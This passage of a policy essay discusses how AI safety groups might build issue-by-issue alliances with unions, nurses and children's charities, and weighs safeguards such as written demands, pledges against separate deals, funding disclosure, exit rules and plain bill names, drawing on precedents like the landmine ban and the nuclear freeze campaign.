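Forming a separate alliance for each issue suits unions, AI ethics researchers and AI safety groups, because their demands overlap in only a few places. The best precedent for this approach is the landmine ban. A safety group could work with nurses on a whistleblower law, with children's charities on audits, and alone on tests for hidden goals.

An alliance formed around a single measure works less well when circumstances change, because the allies haven't agreed on the reasons for the measure and so have no shared basis for adapting it. The nuclear freeze campaign had this trouble when Reagan offered to retire old warheads faster than he built new ones.

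AI changes faster than warheads did, so an alliance's demands can go out of date sooner. Suppose nurses and AI safety groups win a law requiring every hospital to keep a clinician in charge of its AI systems. Two years later, trials show that for some diagnoses the software makes fewer mistakes alone than with a doctor who overrules it. The nurses would still want the rule, to protect their judgement and their jobs. The safety groups might keep supporting it because they fear gradually handing control to machines, or drop it because patients are dying. Their original agreement wouldn't cover what the two sides owed each other in that situation.

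Forming a new alliance for each issue is also slow, and it gives allies less practice in trusting one another. Members of the coalition against the 2025 moratorium only had to agree to oppose it, but by 2026 negotiators were writing different preemption packages for different members. Greene's study of governments suggests that a broader programme can eventually help partners stay together despite their disagreements.

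AI safety groups would probably do best with a mix of all three. They can negotiate most laws with whoever wants the same clause, and use a loose body like the Pro-Human Assembly to oppose measures that threaten everyone, such as a new moratorium. A small expert group should still do the technical drafting on severe risk, where most allies have little to add. None of this requires a permanent coalition with 33 shared principles, although the meetings that produced those principles may have made it easier for union officials and evangelical pastors to contact each other.

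### Safeguards

Whichever form they choose, allies can make a split or a capture less likely. The precedents are uneven.

| Safeguard | Closest precedent | Support from that case |
|---|---|---|
| Written demands | Landmine ban | Strong for one clear measure |
| Pledge against separate deals | Disability groups, 1990 | Strong, but with a popular bill and only for groups in the coalition |
| Disclosure of funding | The OpenAI-funded coalition in California | Partial, since some members left once they knew who paid |
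| Agreed exits | No campaign; the landmine treaty has a notice period | Untested |
| Separate names for separate aims | Canada and Japan on human security | Partial |

Allies should write demands that are closer to bill text than to principles. For a preemption bill, they could list the state laws it must leave in force and the federal duties it must contain. They should write this list before anyone makes an offer, because afterwards each group will be tempted to remember the demands that suit it. Even a written list can fail when the other side controls later drafts, as happened to the freeze campaigners and organic farmers.

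A pledge against separate deals is harder to design for AI than it was for disability rights. If Congress offered a strong power to block dangerous models, few people who fear extinction would refuse it for the sake of a chatbot law, and a promise they would break is worse than none. A weaker pledge might be more believable. Each group could accept gains for itself, but would promise not to endorse any bill that cancelled an ally's existing protections without that ally's consent. Under this rule, groups could have endorsed SB 243, but not KOSA combined with the repeal of SB 53. The rule would also have allowed gay rights groups to accept the narrow employment bill of 2007, which left out transgender workers but took no existing protection from them. No coalition in this history has tried this weaker version. Groups would need to make even a weak pledge publicly, as Garcia did in September,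 so that breaking it would have consequences.

Disclosure works best when outsiders can act on what they learn. Greg Brockman withdrew $25 million from Leading the Future after pressure from tech workers (Curi), who knew about the donation partly because super PACs have to name their donors. Nonprofits usually don't have to, so allies would need to ask one another. A useful rule would cover grants for a group's training programmes and research as well as its lobbying, and require members to report any money AI companies offer them during a negotiation. But openness does not prevent capture. The business council was open about its membership at the UN summits on sustainability, and its view of sustainability still prevailed.

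Exit rules agreed in advance would let a member leave the coalition without a public quarrel. A group might give 30 days' notice before endorsing a rival bill, return any shared money, and promise not to speak for the coalition afterwards. Countries leaving the landmine convention normally have to give six months' notice, which warns their neighbours. A delay that long could be a serious problem in Congress, where leaders can add a clause to a defence bill and hold the vote within days. But even 48 hours' notice would have given the allies time to telephone one another when Blackburn made the moratorium deal in 2025.

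Using separate names is the easiest safeguard and perhaps the least popular with organisers. Canada and Japan came close to this by running separate programmes, though both used the name "human security". AI safety groups could go further by calling a bill on shutdown tests the "Shutdown Tests Bill" and keeping "pro-human" for rallies. A plain name attracts fewer supporters, but legislators would find it harder to pass something else under the same title, as the House did with the Kids Online Safety Act.
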